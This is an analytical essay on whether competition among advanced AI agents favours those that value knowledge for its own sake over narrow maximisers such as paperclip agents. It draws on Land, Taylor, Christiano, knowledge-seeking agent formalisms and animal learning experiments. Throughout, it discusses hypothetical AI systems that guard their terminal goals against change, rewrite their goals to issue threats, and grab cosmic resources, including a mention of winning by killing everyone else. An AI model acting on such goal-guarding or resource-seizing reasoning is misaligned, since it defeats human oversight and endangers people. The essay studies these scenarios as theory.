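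The strength of the selection claim depends on how far this caution sets an agent back. Suppose the pill raises an agent's growth rate from 1 to 2 per cent a year. One agent takes it at once, and another spends ten years finding a safer version that works equally well. The first agent will then hold about 10 per cent more than the second, and the ratio will stay there because both now grow at 2 per cent. But if every later improvement brings the same danger and needs another ten years of checking, the gap will keep widening, and Land's case will be much stronger.

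Even if Land is right that every highly intelligent agent has a strong drive to think, it doesn't follow that thinking is its terminal goal. A marathon runner has to want to train, even on wet mornings, to succeed. But she may want to train only because she wants to win, and she would happily skip training if she could win without it.

In the discussion below the 2026 essay, a critic raised much the same problem. The critic said Land seemed to be claiming that intelligence must be a terminal goal and that nothing else can therefore be one, as if a mind could have only one, and asked for an argument. Another participant, more sympathetic to Land, defended a weaker reading, in which an intelligent system must have a drive to think that its other drives can't defeat, but that drive need not be terminal. This is much easier to believe, but it gives up step 3, because a paperclip agent can have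 such a drive for as long as thinking is the best way to get paperclips.

In the same participant's scenario, the paperclip agent keeps choosing to improve its mind over making paperclips until some time near the end of the universe, then switches. Land's supporters can say that its will to think had a limit, but the limit makes a difference only when there is hardly any growing left to do. Taylor's review compares a paperclip maker with a machine that has humane goals. Both would want to turn most of the Earth into computers and send probes across the galaxy. They would disagree about how to use the resources they gained, but this would probably matter only after millions of years. Until then they would do much the same things, so selection could hardly favour one over the other.

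An agent that values thought terminally can also have other terminal goals. The critic's example is wanting to be friends forever, which means wanting both friends to keep growing in ways that interest each other. Taylor also thinks that a will to think is compatible with wanting friendship. She suggests that admitting to such wants may even help, because they are then less likely to interfere with thinking.

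The sympathetic participant also suggested a better version of step 3, based on how minds work rather than on what intelligence logically requires. A mind might have one part that scores possible futures by a simple rule, such as counting paperclips, and other parts that learn and plan. The scoring part could stay simple as the others became more capable, developed drives of their own and found ways around it. People may be a little like this, since we don't always do what our brains' reward systems encourage. It could well happen to a badly designed machine. But this explains only how an agent might lose its original goal, and the drives that took over could be for almost anything. As the participant acknowledged, someone could accept all of this and still expect the machine to settle on a fixed goal later.

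### Fitness in every niche

*No Strong Orthogonality* contrasts intelligence with shells, claws and camouflage, which solve local problems. A heavy shell is useful on the seabed but would hinder an animal that flies. Intelligence lets its owner find new solutions when conditions change, so the essay calls it "fitness across niches". On this view, an agent that fills the universe with copies of one object has stopped improving, and better systems will overrun it.

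This supports claim B, that agents which seek more knowledge and computing power gain ground. Whether they always do depends on how many resources thinking uses, which a later section covers. The support for claim C is much weaker, because an equally intelligent paperclip agent has the same advantage in every new environment. It would be vulnerable if it covered planets with paperclips while its rivals were still growing, but it can foresee this and wait to make them.

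The essay partly accepts the point, granting that an agent can do science without valuing it for its own sake. It then argues that selection also favours agents whose motives hold up under surprises they couldn't have planned for. This is probably where the knowledge-seeking agent has its best chance of an advantage, because it will study things that have no foreseeable use. Some of them will turn out to be useful, and an agent that studied only what it expected to need would miss them.

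Suppose that each apparently useless research project uses one unit of energy, and that one in a hundred leads to a discovery that yields 200 units. On average, the projects return twice the energy they use. But the paperclip agent can learn this from the history of science and run as many projects as its rival does. If later discoveries yield only 50 units, the average return falls to half a unit. The paperclip agent then stops, while the knowledge-seeking agent continues and loses half the energy it uses. So the knowledge-seeking agent has an advantage only while its rival underestimates the value of surprises. That could last a long time, because nobody has good statistics on kinds of discovery that have never been made before.

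### What it costs to keep a narrow goal

Bostrom thinks a machine that counts sand or makes paperclips would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. *No Strong Orthogonality* is about what happens after such a machine is created. According to the essay, a paperclip agent would have to learn enough science and strategy to win. It would have to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent as its whole picture of the world changed, and keep paperclips as its terminal goal after discovering that it wants them by accident. It would also have to refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptive, and defend itself against rivals that pursue general capability directly.

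An agent that values intelligence for itself must also learn science and fend off rivals, so those two costs give it no advantage. The other costs might give it one.

People know what a paperclip is well enough for everyday purposes. An agent that understood matter far better than we do might find that "paperclip" didn't correspond to anything very definite, and it would have to decide which arrangements of particles to count. The essay argues that in ruthless competition, an agent that has to translate its goal in this way may lose to agents that work directly with what exists.

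How much the translation matters depends on how the work grows as the agent gets bigger. Suppose an agent has a million processors and uses a thousand of them, or 0.1 per cent, to keep its concept up to date. If the job stays the same size while the agent grows to a billion processors, the share falls to one in a million, and any disadvantage practically disappears. But if every new processor has to check its plans against the concept, the share stays at 0.1 per cent and the disadvantage lasts. The essay doesn't say which to expect. The paperclip agent might also postpone most of the work, since it can gather energy for a long time without knowing exactly what will count as a paperclip.

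An agent that wants more intelligence for its own sake also has to decide what "intelligence" means, including whether a faster calculator has more of it than a slower one, whether a library has any, and whether two copies of a mind count for more than one. A better theory of minds could undermine its answers as badly as a better theory of matter undermines the meaning of "paperclip".

A knowledge-seeking agent might avoid the problem by counting whatever helps it win as intelligence. But then its real goal is winning, and it will abandon any research that doesn't help. The essay sometimes describes the winners as optimising for intelligence and sometimes as seeking power. These are different agents, and if directness wins, the power-seeker should also beat the knowledge-seeking agent.

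According to the essay, it is hard to believe that an agent could conquer the world and never notice that its goal was left over from training. The agent would surely notice, but it is less obvious what it would do about it. Parents who learn that evolution gave them their love for their children don't usually stop loving them. The essay itself accepts that no argument can move every possible mind, so learning where a goal came from need not change it. A love of intelligence would also have an accidental origin.

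A paperclip agent has no reason to refuse a change that makes it a better planner and leaves its goal alone. Refusing changes would put it at a disadvantage only if some improvements inevitably changed its goal too, which is possible. Taylor writes in her review that research on machine goals has shown that it is hard to keep instrumental and terminal goals apart, and that in a poorly designed system, subordinate processes with their own aims could take over. She therefore considers a stable paperclip maker very hard to build on purpose. But she sees no good reason to doubt that one is possible in theory, and she asks how anything would defeat it if it already existed.

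These disadvantages may exist, but step 5 holds only if they last and are larger than the corresponding disadvantages of valuing intelligence for itself. Nobody has yet measured their relative size or how long they last.

### The observations that would count against it

The essay lists five findings that would weaken its case:

- Increasingly capable models perfectly preserve their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world.
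- Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards keeping more options open in general.
- Agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments.
- Reflection does not tend to unsettle parochial goals, in people or in AI systems.
- A singleton locks in a narrow goal before selection can act. (This would make the thesis less comforting, the essay says, even if it still held in the long run.)

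The essay deserves credit for naming them, but only the contest between agents that optimise for intelligence and agents with narrow targets tests C directly. Three of the others are about whether goals change, and an agent could switch from wanting paperclips to wanting staples without valuing intelligence any more than before. Even the contest would need careful design. A narrow agent that couldn't learn would probably lose, but that would be evidence for B. Testing C would require two equally able agents, one that values learning for its own sake and one that learns in order to make paperclips, and enough time for a small difference in growth to show. One commenter, who agreed with one part of the essay and disputed another, had a little trouble making even the part they agreed with concrete enough to bet on.

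### Goals that shift without a direction

Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis is a weaker claim and easier to defend. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals are independent, like two directions at right angles on a graph. Land holds that more intelligence leads towards one particular goal, and he calls this view the diagonal. Taylor thinks both views are wrong. She first argued this in her review, and then in *The Obliqueness Thesis* without relying on Land's philosophy.

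Taylor expects less intelligent agents to have less consistent preferences, because avoiding every inconsistency that a trader could exploit takes a great deal of computation. To that extent, what an agent wants depends on how intelligent it is. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. It starts with tea and pays a trader a penny to swap it for juice, another to swap the juice for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. It ends up with tea again, three pennies poorer. A more intelligent agent would notice the circle and break it.

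But the agent can break the circle by reversing any one of its three preferences. Depending on which one it reverses, it will like tea, coffee or juice best, and all three results are equally consistent. Taylor argues more generally that even a perfectly consistent agent could have many different goals, which is why she rejects the diagonal as well.

Thinking can also extend an agent's goals to things it couldn't imagine before. Taylor asks how a rabbit would want stars to be arranged into computers. The rabbit's values don't cover the question, and a rabbit clever enough to understand it would have to work out an answer. She sees some room for free choice in this, and different rabbits might choose differently.

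Gillis argues in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* that a possible kind of mind may still be unstable or vanishingly unlikely. This is a fair warning against expecting a paperclip agent just because one is possible. But even if such an agent would be unstable, that doesn't tell us what it would become.

*No Strong Orthogonality* accepts the obliqueness thesis and adds a direction, towards more intelligence. The direction has to come from selection, because the thesis doesn't imply one. If goals drift at random, some agents that want paperclips will come to love learning, and others will change the opposite way. C is true only if the agents that love learning then grow faster, which again depends on how much they lose by pursuing learning for its own sake. Taylor expects agents with a will to think to win in the long run, but says they may be at a disadvantage in combat readiness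 for a while, because they tend to avoid attacking others without strong evidence that those others don't think.

### Changing goals to bargain better

Competition could also change terminal goals without any agent shrinking or dying. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström, 2020) argues that an advanced machine might rewrite its own goals to become better at cooperating, bargaining, making promises and threats, and resisting blackmail. This would work only if other agents could see at least part of its goals and treated it differently because of them. The paper suggests that machines under heavy competition might end up with nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing others.

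Suppose two agents have found 100 tonnes of iron. The first proposes how to divide it, and if the second refuses, neither gets any. If the second agent only wants iron for paperclips, it will accept a single tonne, since one is better than none. The first agent knows this and offers one. But suppose the second agent first rewrites itself, and lets the first see it do so, so that it would rather have nothing than accept less than 40 tonnes. The first agent then does best to offer 40, so the second gets 39 tonnes more than if it had kept its old goal, which is a better result even by the standards of that goal.

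This fails if the first agent has also rewritten itself and will not settle for less than 70 tonnes, because the two demands can't both be met and the iron stays in the ground. Rewriting a goal is also a drastic way to become credible. An agent that could bind itself to refuse bad offers, perhaps by handing the decision to a machine it can't override, would get its 40 tonnes and still want paperclips.

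Still, the argument gives a paperclip agent a reason of its own to change what it wants, which is hard to find in Land's argument or the 2026 essay. It weakens the assumption that advanced agents would always guard their terminal goals. But it gives C little support, because it favours goals that help in negotiations, such as a hatred of unfair offers or a strong dislike of breaking promises, and does not single out a love of learning. It could even favour some of the rigidity that the essay treats as a disadvantage, since others have more reason to believe an agent's promises and threats when they can see its goals and don't expect its next discovery to change them.

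## Can agents with other terminal goals keep up?

The main reply to claim C is that selection acts on what agents do, so a paperclip agent that invests as well as a knowledge-seeking agent will grow just as fast. Its terminal goal can't affect who wins if that goal doesn't change its behaviour until the competition is over.

An equation from evolutionary game theory makes the point exact. The *replicator equation*, which Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, applies to groups with different values, gives the rate at which a group's share of a population changes. If there are two groups, *x* is the share of one of them, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the growth rates of that group and its rival, then

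dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f₁ − f₂)

Terminal goals don't appear in the equation, so they matter only if they change the growth rates. If the two rates are equal, the right-hand side is zero and both groups keep their initial shares, whether those were 50% each or 99% and 1%.

The more complete instrumental convergence is, the less selection favours one terminal goal over another. Anyone who argues that agents that value knowledge for its own sake will win because knowledge is useful must therefore assume that convergence fails in some way that favours curiosity. Convergence does fail for modest goals, such as delivering one quart of milk, and agents with such goals may well fall behind. But curious agents would still have to compete with agents that have ambitious goals involving paperclips.

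### The argument from patience

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this reply in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), which argues against the idea that evolution will eliminate altruism and leave only self-interest. He imagines that he wants to fill the universe with happy people and that a rival wants to fill it with copies of itself. He would first gather resources too, or join with others to stop the rival's expansion, and only later use what he had gained to make people happy.

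History seems to count against this, because the animals and organisations that spread have often been the ones with a drive to spread. Christiano attributes this to two limitations. Animals rarely plan backwards from a distant result, so evolution could only give them short-sighted urges that happen to make them multiply. People also pass on their values badly. Parents can't choose what their children will care about, and a foundation drifts towards the values of whoever it can hire.

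Christiano also concedes that organisations which value expansion for its own sake can expand aggressively, while others find it hard to expand as a means without compromising their values. Coming from an opponent, this is some of the better evidence for something like C. A charity that regards growth as a means may have to argue repeatedly about whether to grow, while a company that just wants to be big can avoid that argument. But the advantage here comes from valuing growth, and a university that loved learning might have the same arguments as the charity. He also expects the difference to disappear among agents that plan well over long periods and can pass on their goals intact.

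A commenter on the post doubted that such agents would survive long enough to matter. Christiano answered that a competitor unable to reason about the future looks weak in the long run, unless it first wins an irreversible victory, for example by killing everyone else. The commenter replied that the agents with stable goals and long-range plans that people manage to build in time might be too inefficient to compete with messier designs. If so, whichever messy design happened to work would win, and its goals could be almost anything.

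Among agents that plan well, Christiano thinks selection favours patience, and he calls this one of the most solid features of an uncertain future. Patient investors earn more and end up with most of the wealth. People who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it. In politics, people who care how the government will look in a hundred years will use their influence on that, while others use theirs to win today.

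### Patient fanatics

Christiano concluded that if patient people win, and most people's long-term values are reasonably kind, the future should turn out well by his standards. In a critique, Neil Crawford at first grants that patient groups grow faster, but points out that fanatics can also be patient.

In one of Crawford's models, people with kind long-term values begin as 1 per cent of the population and grow at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics begin as 0.2 per cent and grow at 1.8, and everyone else grows at 1. The kind group's share peaks at just over 20 per cent, by which time fanatics already make up about half the population.

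Another of Crawford's models supports the opposite conclusion. A kind group has a constant growth factor of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups take turns having a growth factor of 2 and otherwise shrink, with a factor of 0.8. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the kind one, but the kind group can still come to outnumber them because each fanatical group spends most of its time shrinking.

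These models weaken Christiano's optimism much more than they weaken the reply to C. A paperclip agent is in effect a patient fanatic, and the reply does not depend on the winners being kind. If anything, the models illustrate that many different goals remain after impatient agents have dropped out.

Crawford also doubts that selection reliably favours patience. People who care about the far future see more at stake in a drastic step, are more aware that its effects are uncertain, and may be less sure that their present values are the right ones. They may therefore hesitate to take steps that others would take. A politician who thinks only of the next election can still affect the next century, for example by withdrawing from a climate treaty.

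That politician has influenced the future without accumulating resources, but claim D is about who holds the most resources. Hesitation is a more serious worry, because an agent that delays expanding loses ground. But a paperclip agent has no doubts about its values to slow it down, and a knowledge-seeking agent might well want to study a drastic step before taking it.

### Copying a rival's strategy

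Six years later, Christiano put the idea in a more general form in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI system could use to shape the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources but different goals has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much *flexible influence*, meaning influence they can later use for whatever they want. The same assumption can be made about any two agents, and if it holds for both, each should keep roughly the share it began with.

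The name comes from a proof that the second player in games such as noughts and crosses can't have a method that always wins. If she had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow her method himself, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. Competition for resources lacks this symmetry, so the name is only an analogy.

The assumption depends on several conditions. One is patience, though a paperclip agent's patience needn't be unlimited. Suppose its resources grow by 10 per cent a period, and it values a paperclip next period at 0.95 of a paperclip now. Waiting turns one paperclip into 1.10, which it values at 1.045, so it waits. If it valued next period's paperclip at only 0.85, waiting would be worth 0.935 and it would make the paperclip at once. The threshold is about 0.91, and any agent above it reinvests everything, so extra patience brings no extra growth.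 If growth later slows to 1 per cent, the threshold rises to 0.99 and many agents that used to wait will start making paperclips.

The agent must also be free to use any means its rival uses, and it must be able to store its goal with few resources while it waits (the previous section covered the burden of keeping a narrow goal). Finally, it must be able to copy its rival's strategy. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, objected that people may not understand a complex or subtle strategy well enough to use it. This objection is strong where people compete with much more capable machines, and weaker where both competitors are advanced agents of similar ability. Even then, a knowledge-seeking agent could gain a lead by keeping its discoveries secret, or by working from theories its rival hasn't yet bothered to learn.

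Dai and Christiano also disagreed about how much a single setback matters. Christiano had argued that if people care less about the long term than an AI system does, the system may gain a one-time advantage, but the basic dynamics stay the same. Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of what the universe has to offer. Both can be right, because an agent that uses up half its resources at the start and then reinvests everything will always have half of what it could have had, a great loss by its own standards. But C requires that its rival keep gaining on it, and that doesn't happen here.

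A comment headed *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* adds that some goals may make influence easier to gather. It is easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue goals people can check, and easier to coordinate around simple goals. An agent that delegates work to a million subordinates would presumably also have more trouble with goals that are complex or hard to check. This probably favours the paperclip agent, because counting paperclips is much easier than finding out whether someone has really understood something.

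According to the same comment, a supporting argument by Jessica Taylor requires zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Real competitors can threaten to destroy things they both want. A small group can also gain ground by leaving a large one to pay for protection against a shared danger. In these cases, small or ruthless agents have the advantage, whatever their terminal goals.

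### Equal incomes, different spending

Suppose the paperclip agent and the knowledge-seeking agent start with equal resources and both earn 10 per cent a period. The paperclip agent is patient and reinvests everything. The knowledge-seeking agent spends two of its ten percentage points on facts of no practical use, such as the exact history of a dead star, so it grows at 8 per cent. After 100 periods the paperclip agent holds about 6.3 times as much:

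(1.10 / 1.08)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 6.3

Its share of their combined resources has risen from 50 to 86 per cent. If the knowledge-seeking agent had spent only a fifth of a point on useless facts, the ratio would be about 1.2.

An impatient paperclip agent could lose the same contest. If it used three points a period to make paperclips, it would grow at 7 per cent, and after 100 periods the knowledge-seeking agent would hold about 2.5 times as much. The outcome here depends on how much each agent consumes along the way.

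### What a knowledge-seeking agent wants

Researchers have defined knowledge-seeking agents mathematically, which helps explain why one might study a dead star. They started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a reward-maximising agent with unlimited computing power. Someone has to decide what AIXI is rewarded for. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent that doesn't need anyone to choose its rewards, because its goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible.

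*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes two versions. An *entropy-seeking* agent wants observations that it considers improbable. An *information-seeking* agent wants observations that change its beliefs about how the world works. For an observation *e* and hypotheses *h* about the world, the quantities they care about are

surprise = −log₂ P(e)

information gained = Σ_h P(h|e) log₂ [P(h|e) / P(h)]

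Each agent chooses the plan with the highest expected total over its lifetime.

The entropy-seeking agent and the information-seeking agent want the same things in a world without chance, but they can differ when outcomes are random. Suppose a sealed crate is equally likely to contain iron or sand. Opening it gives one bit of surprise and one bit of information, so both agents want to look inside. Now give them a coin that they know to be fair. Every toss gives another bit of surprise but no information, because neither result changes what they believe about the coin. The entropy-seeking agent could keep tossing it for ever, while the information-seeking agent has no reason to toss it.

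In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) developed the information-seeking version for environments that involve chance. They proved that it doesn't mistake noise for information and that it learns to predict the results of actions it never takes. It also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, presumably because a trap would limit further learning.

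So valuing knowledge need not make an agent reckless, though a demand to be right about everything might. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies reward-seeking agents that are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying things to be sure of missing nothing, and some of the things it tries may kill or disable it.

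Neither formula has a term for usefulness. The value of the perfect test in the earlier example depended on the value of the safe option, but to an information-seeking agent the same test is worth one bit in every case. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that knowledge-seeking agents don't have to balance exploring against exploiting what they already know, so they can concentrate on exploring. This helps them learn faster, but an agent in competition also has to defend its mines and build new ones.

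The formulas contain no terms for mines, energy or telescopes either. A knowledge-seeking agent gathers resources only because they will help it learn more later, which is the same kind of reasoning the paperclip agent uses. It may even have no terminal reason to keep growing once it has learned all it can. If it starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, for example, it can expect to gain at most ten bits in total.

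The knowledge-seeking agent can also copy the paperclip agent. The formal versions add up information over a lifetime, counting a bit learned late as much as a bit learned early. With a long enough lifetime, the agent would therefore learn more by reinvesting the two points and studying the dead star once growth had slowed. It would then grow at 10 per cent, and neither agent would outgrow the other.

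Some facts, though, can be learned only for a limited time. A supernova fades, and a language is lost when its last speaker dies. Because the knowledge-seeking agent values knowledge terminally, it has a reason to spend resources on learning such facts now, even if they will never be useful, while the paperclip agent can leave its iron in the ground for a million years. This spending slows the knowledge-seeking agent down.

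### Where copying fails

The strategy-stealing assumption is certainly false for some goals. An agent that wanted above all to run an endless calculation as fast as it could would use up its processors while its rivals built more. But C requires the assumption to fail in a way that favours agents that value knowledge for its own sake over those that value it only as a means. Critics of the assumption have suggested several traits that could give an agent an advantage its rivals can't copy, but few of these traits would favour agents that value knowledge for its own sake.

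The most striking case is the *locust*, an agent that wants only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, a locust might burn all of it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. A paperclip agent wouldn't copy this, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips. Two agents that both want to keep galaxies intact could agree not to burn them, but the paperclip agent couldn't make that bargain with a locust, because the locust wants to burn them.

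A locust would probably have to be very intelligent to build spacecraft and outwit its rivals, but it wants intelligence only as a means. Selection would favour its terminal desire for expansion. A knowledge-seeking agent would be at least as reluctant as the paperclip agent to burn a galaxy it hadn't studied. Locusts are therefore a good reason to doubt that all terminal goals do equally well, but they give little support to the idea that knowledge-seeking agents would win. The size of the locusts' advantage, which a later section discusses, depends on facts about space travel and defence.

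Moral constraints are a more familiar handicap. An agent that refuses to lie, steal or start wars can't copy a rival that does all three, which gives agents without scruples an advantage. But paperclip agents and knowledge-seeking agents may both lack scruples, so this gives neither much advantage over the other. Taylor's point that agents with a will to think may be slow to attack counts slightly against knowledge-seeking agents.

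An agent has an advantage in a conflict if it has nothing irreplaceable to lose. An agent that cares about people has to keep fragile human bodies alive, which gives an enemy something to threaten. A paperclip agent can avoid this problem by making no paperclips until the danger has passed. A knowledge-seeking agent can keep copies of its records in many places, but it can't back up an ocean it hasn't explored yet, so it is more vulnerable than the paperclip agent.

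Some agents might not care what their descendants want. They could grow faster than others because they wouldn't use resources to check that each new copy keeps the original goal. A knowledge-seeking agent that wants its successors to value knowledge has to do the same checking as a paperclip agent. Indifference is also an odd trait for selection to favour, because an indifferent lineage's goal may change from paperclips to staples in a generation, so the lineage could grow very large without making any particular terminal goal more common.

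Persuasion is the most likely way for a love of knowledge to give an agent an advantage. If some goals are easier to argue for, agents that hold them can win allies, money and protection that others can't. People would probably rather help an agent that wants to understand the universe than one that wants to turn it into paperclips. But the ideologies of Crawford's fanatics have spread fast in times of fear, so persuasion may not reliably favour love of knowledge. The paperclip agent could also claim to love knowledge, so the advantage would be secure only if others could inspect its goals. It would also last only while the agents open to persuasion still held useful resources.

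Less reflective agents may also gain ground by acting before others have finished thinking. If the first probe to reach a galaxy can hold it with few resources, an agent that launches today may beat one that spends a century deciding whether to launch. The hasty agent would keep the galaxy even if further thought might make it regret the launch. Both a paperclip agent and an agent that values knowledge for its own sake could settle for a rough answer and launch, but the second has an extra reason to keep thinking.

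## When more thinking is a disadvantage

Claim B is that agents that seek more knowledge, invention and computing power gain ground on those that seek less. But thinking uses energy, time and hardware that an agent could put into mines or spacecraft instead. A commenter on the 2026 essay made this the main objection to Land's view.

The objection starts from *bounded rationality*, the idea that real agents have limited time and computing power to make decisions. All thinking uses up negentropy, which here means roughly energy that can still do useful work. The commenter argued that selection therefore works against long deliberation, detailed models of the world and any intelligence an agent could do without, so a fairly stupid agent can beat a fairly clever one. The commenter thought something like this might explain why animals aren't perfectly rational and why evolution took so long to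 produce humans.

### How much thinking pays for itself

Suppose an agent spends *c* units of energy a year on thinking, and the thinking brings in 10√c units. The energy left over for growth is

growth = 10√c − c

The square root builds in diminishing returns, since four times as much thinking brings in only twice as much energy.

| Spent on thinking (c) | Brought in | Left for growth |
|---|---|---|
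| 16 | 40 | 24 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 36 | 60 | 24 |
| 50 | 70.7 | 20.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

Growth peaks at *c* = 25. B is true only below that point, where agents that think more grow faster. An agent that spends 100 doesn't grow at all.

Small mistakes near the peak have little effect on growth. An agent that spends 16 or 36 instead of 25 loses only one unit of growth a year. Slightly too much curiosity would therefore be hard to notice for a long time.

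Now suppose that a new resource doubles the return to 20√c. The best *c* rises from 25 to 100, a level of thinking that produced no growth under the old conditions. An agent that spends 100 now grows by 100, while one that still spends 25 grows by only 75.

*The evolution of lossy compression* (2015) has a similar model of perception, in which an organism's fitness depends on how many errors it makes and on the resources it uses to avoid them. For any trade-off between the two, one solution is best. If evolution finds a more efficient way to process information, finer distinctions become worth making. The same should hold for advanced agents when computing becomes cheaper (a later section covers the prices of AI models).

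### New resources and mixed groups

One participant replied to the commenter that intelligence acquires negentropy as well as using it up, so the objection depends heavily on the word "unnecessary". The species that thinks most on Earth has also ended up with most of the available energy, which the participant thought put the burden of proof on the other side.

The commenter had already accepted that more intelligence has repeatedly opened up new sources of energy, which is why history seems to show a trend towards greater intelligence. But the commenter doubted that there would always be another source to find, and thought that when the energy supply is fixed, the most competitive agent often isn't the most intelligent.

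Both positions fit the model. Suppose an agent, whether it seeks knowledge or paperclips, spends 36 instead of 25, and the extra research has a 1 per cent chance each year of finding the resource that doubles the return. On average the search takes 100 years, during which the agent loses 100 units of growth. It then grows by 75 units a year more than a rival with only the old resource, so it makes up the loss in less than two years. If there is nothing to find, it loses a unit a year for as long as it keeps looking.

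A rival could also let others do the research and copy the results. In a comment on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a reader pointed to ants, which succeed by being well adapted to their surroundings without being clever, and imagined huge numbers of simple agents that reproduce quickly using almost no resources and steal useful mechanisms from their competitors. The reply was that ants aren't competing with us for the universe, and if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That seems right about ants, but ants can't copy our inventions. An agent that could copy a new weapon soon after its first use would be much harder to outpace.

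Another participant expected competition to produce an ecosystem of agents with different levels of intelligence. They argued that in a war in space, more self-replicating probes wouldn't help a side with a bad strategy, so the winning groups would use several kinds of thinking, including very intelligent kinds.

Suppose a fleet has one planner and 99 miners. Spending c units a year on thinking brings in 20√c units for the planner, but only 2√c for a miner, because mining is routine. The planner does best to spend 100 and each miner 1, which leaves the fleet with 199 units a year. If the planner also spends only 1, the fleet is left with 118. If every miner spends 100, each loses 80 units a year and the fleet soon collapses. The best fleet therefore needs one very intelligent member, but its other 99 members do hardly any thinking.

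The essay's author gave a different answer, that thinking for longer is not the same as being more intelligent. An intelligent agent can think hard when it needs to, but doesn't do so all the time. This would save a lot of energy, although the agent would still have to build processors out of material it could have used for something else. But this description fits the paperclip agent better than the knowledge-seeking agent, which has a reason to keep thinking after the thinking stops being useful.

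### Flies, wasps and guppies

Learning should help an animal wherever conditions vary, yet most animals learn only moderately well. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* gives three possible reasons. Selection may not favour better learning, the population may lack the inherited variation for selection to act on, or better learning may harm the animal more than it helps. Only the third reason directly supports the bounded-rationality objection.

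Fruit flies provide some evidence against the second. The biologists Mery and Kawecki compared a line of flies that learned well with a line that learned badly. *Transgenerational loss and recovery of early learning ability in foraging predatory mites* notes that both lines came from the same original population, so that population must have contained the variation needed for better learning. But crosses between such lines suggest that the improvement depends strongly on particular combinations of genes, which may be harder for natural selection to build up than the effects of single genes.

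Whether learning is worthwhile also depends on how the environment changes. Suppose a fly must choose between a blue flower and a yellow one, and only one has nectar. If the blue flower has the nectar in 90 per cent of generations, a fly with an inborn preference for blue will be right 90 per cent of the time. A fly that learns from experience might be right 80 per cent of the time and spend a tenth of its feeding time learning, which cuts its success to about 72 per cent, so it does worse than the fly that never learns. If the nectar switches at random between generations, the inborn preference is right only half the time and the learner does better. If the nectar also switches from hour to hour, choosing from experience is no better than guessing, and the time spent learning is wasted.

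*Origins of Knowledge* describes an experiment in which Dunlap and Stephens tested the importance of reliability on real flies. For dozens of generations, they paired an unpleasant taste with a colour or an odour. The results supported the idea that a species evolves to learn the kinds of association that were reliable in its past. This is narrower than a general tendency to learn, because the flies' ancestors gained from learning some associations and not others.

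The disadvantages of learning are sometimes hard to find. *What are the costs of learning?* (Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues, 2019) studied a parasitoid wasp, whose young feed on other insects, and concluded that modest trade-offs do not account for the disadvantages of fast learning. Some animals clearly gain from learning. Grasshoppers that learned better also grew faster, according to *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence*, a review of the benefits and disadvantages of cognition. The same review lists energy use, time and exposure to predators among the possible disadvantages of learning.

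Breeding experiments with guppies changed the size of their brains. Kotrschal and colleagues started with three groups of 75 breeding pairs. They could weigh a fish's brain only after dissecting it, so they let each pair produce at least two broods before killing the parents. They then bred from the young of the parents with the largest brains for their body length and, separately, from the young of those with the smallest. In the first round they used the top and bottom quarters of the pairs, and in later generations the 30 most extreme pairs. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the three large-brained and three small-brained lines that resulted.

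The lines differed in relative brain size by 9 per cent after only two generations, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*. By the fifth generation, they differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons.

The larger brains seem to have helped with some tasks. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones in a learning test, though Healy and Rowe questioned whether this showed that larger brains make fish better learners. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). In *A larger brain confers a benefit* (2014), Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues then found that large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. But in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, some of the same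 researchers gave 96 females a test in which the correct choice kept switching, and found that brain size did not predict how they learned.

Brains use a great deal of energy, and *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* cites work on these guppies among the evidence that animals with larger brains have less of other energy-hungry tissues. It reports that brain size affected the survival of females under threat from predators but not that of males. A larger brain can therefore be worth its energy for females but not for males in the same environment. Since a few generations of breeding were enough to enlarge the brain, wild guppies could presumably have evolved larger brains if these had been worth having.

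An animal can't switch off half its brain when food is short, whereas an advanced agent could switch off half its processors. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how much thinking would be best for an advanced agent, but they make it hard to believe that selection always favours more thinking.

### Useful perception and accurate perception

What an agent knows matters as well as how much it thinks. The psychologist Donald Hoffman argues that our senses evolved to guide useful behaviour, much as icons on a computer screen help us use the machine without showing how it works. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, offers a mathematical proof that selection can favour useful perception over accurate perception.

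An animal that follows the "Truth" strategy works out the most likely state of each place it could go, then goes to the place whose most likely state is best for it. An animal that follows the "Fitness-only" strategy works out the average payoff of each place and goes to the place where that average is highest.

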